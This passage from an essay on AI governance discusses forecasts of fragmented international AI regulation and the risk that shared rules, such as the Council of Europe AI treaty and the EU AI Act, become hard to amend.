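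These outcomes can change if governments learn that separate rules have greater drawbacks than they thought, or if a new technology alters what they want. Different parts of AI policy can also belong in different rows of the table.

Lancieri and colleagues expected AI regulation to fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They thought governments cared too much about leading in AI to accept another country's rules. Companies can add to the pressure, as Apple and Meta did when they withheld AI products from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. But large AI models are expensive to build, so friendly countries might harmonise some rules to share a bigger market. Broad harmonisation would probably require something like an international consensus that AI threatens humanity.

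The events of 2026 mostly fit this forecast, though a forecast of fragmentation with some cooperation is hard to prove wrong. It also included a more specific possibility, that the United States and Europe might harmonise rules partly to isolate China. Trump's restrictions on China's access to chips are consistent with that, but he has also opened an AI dialogue with China. Governments may find it easier to cooperate with a rival on preventing accidents than to agree with an ally on how to regulate hiring software. In the model, two countries gain more from a common rule when an accident could harm both, even if they dislike each other.

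### Can coordination freeze a poor rule?

A rule that many countries share can be harder for any one of them to fix, so more coordination is not always better. Some legal scholars raised this worry about the EU's part in the Council of Europe negotiations before the treaty was finished.

The AI Act relies on product-safety methods, which work best when people can estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be. They work less well for a loss of dignity, or for many small intrusions that only become serious together. The Council of Europe can write treaties about rights directly, and an early draft of its AI treaty contained general principles for all AI systems that could have covered harms the AI Act missed.

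But in November 2022 EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate a treaty for the EU. Under the draft instructions, the Commission would seek a treaty that was fully compatible with the AI Act, used a similar risk-based approach and gave technical standards an important role. The scholars feared that the EU would write the AI Act's weaknesses into the treaty. If the EU later wanted stronger international protection, it would have to persuade other countries to reopen a text it had asked for.

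The final treaty partly addresses this objection because it still contains broad principles, including human dignity, equality and privacy, and allows countries to protect people more than it requires. The EU can therefore strengthen the AI Act without anyone else's permission. The treaty also lets governments choose how to cover private companies. This is a weakness, but it can't be blamed on the EU alone, since the United States had pressed for governments to have that choice.

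The worry about rules becoming hard to change is more convincing for the treaty itself. An amendment takes effect only after every member has accepted it, so each new member makes the text harder to change. This does little harm while the treaty consists of general principles, which people can apply to new kinds of AI without rewriting them. It would do much more harm if the treaty set technical limits. If governments agreed on a fixed computing threshold and needed unanimity to change it, a single country could keep it in place long after developers had learned to build dangerous models below it.
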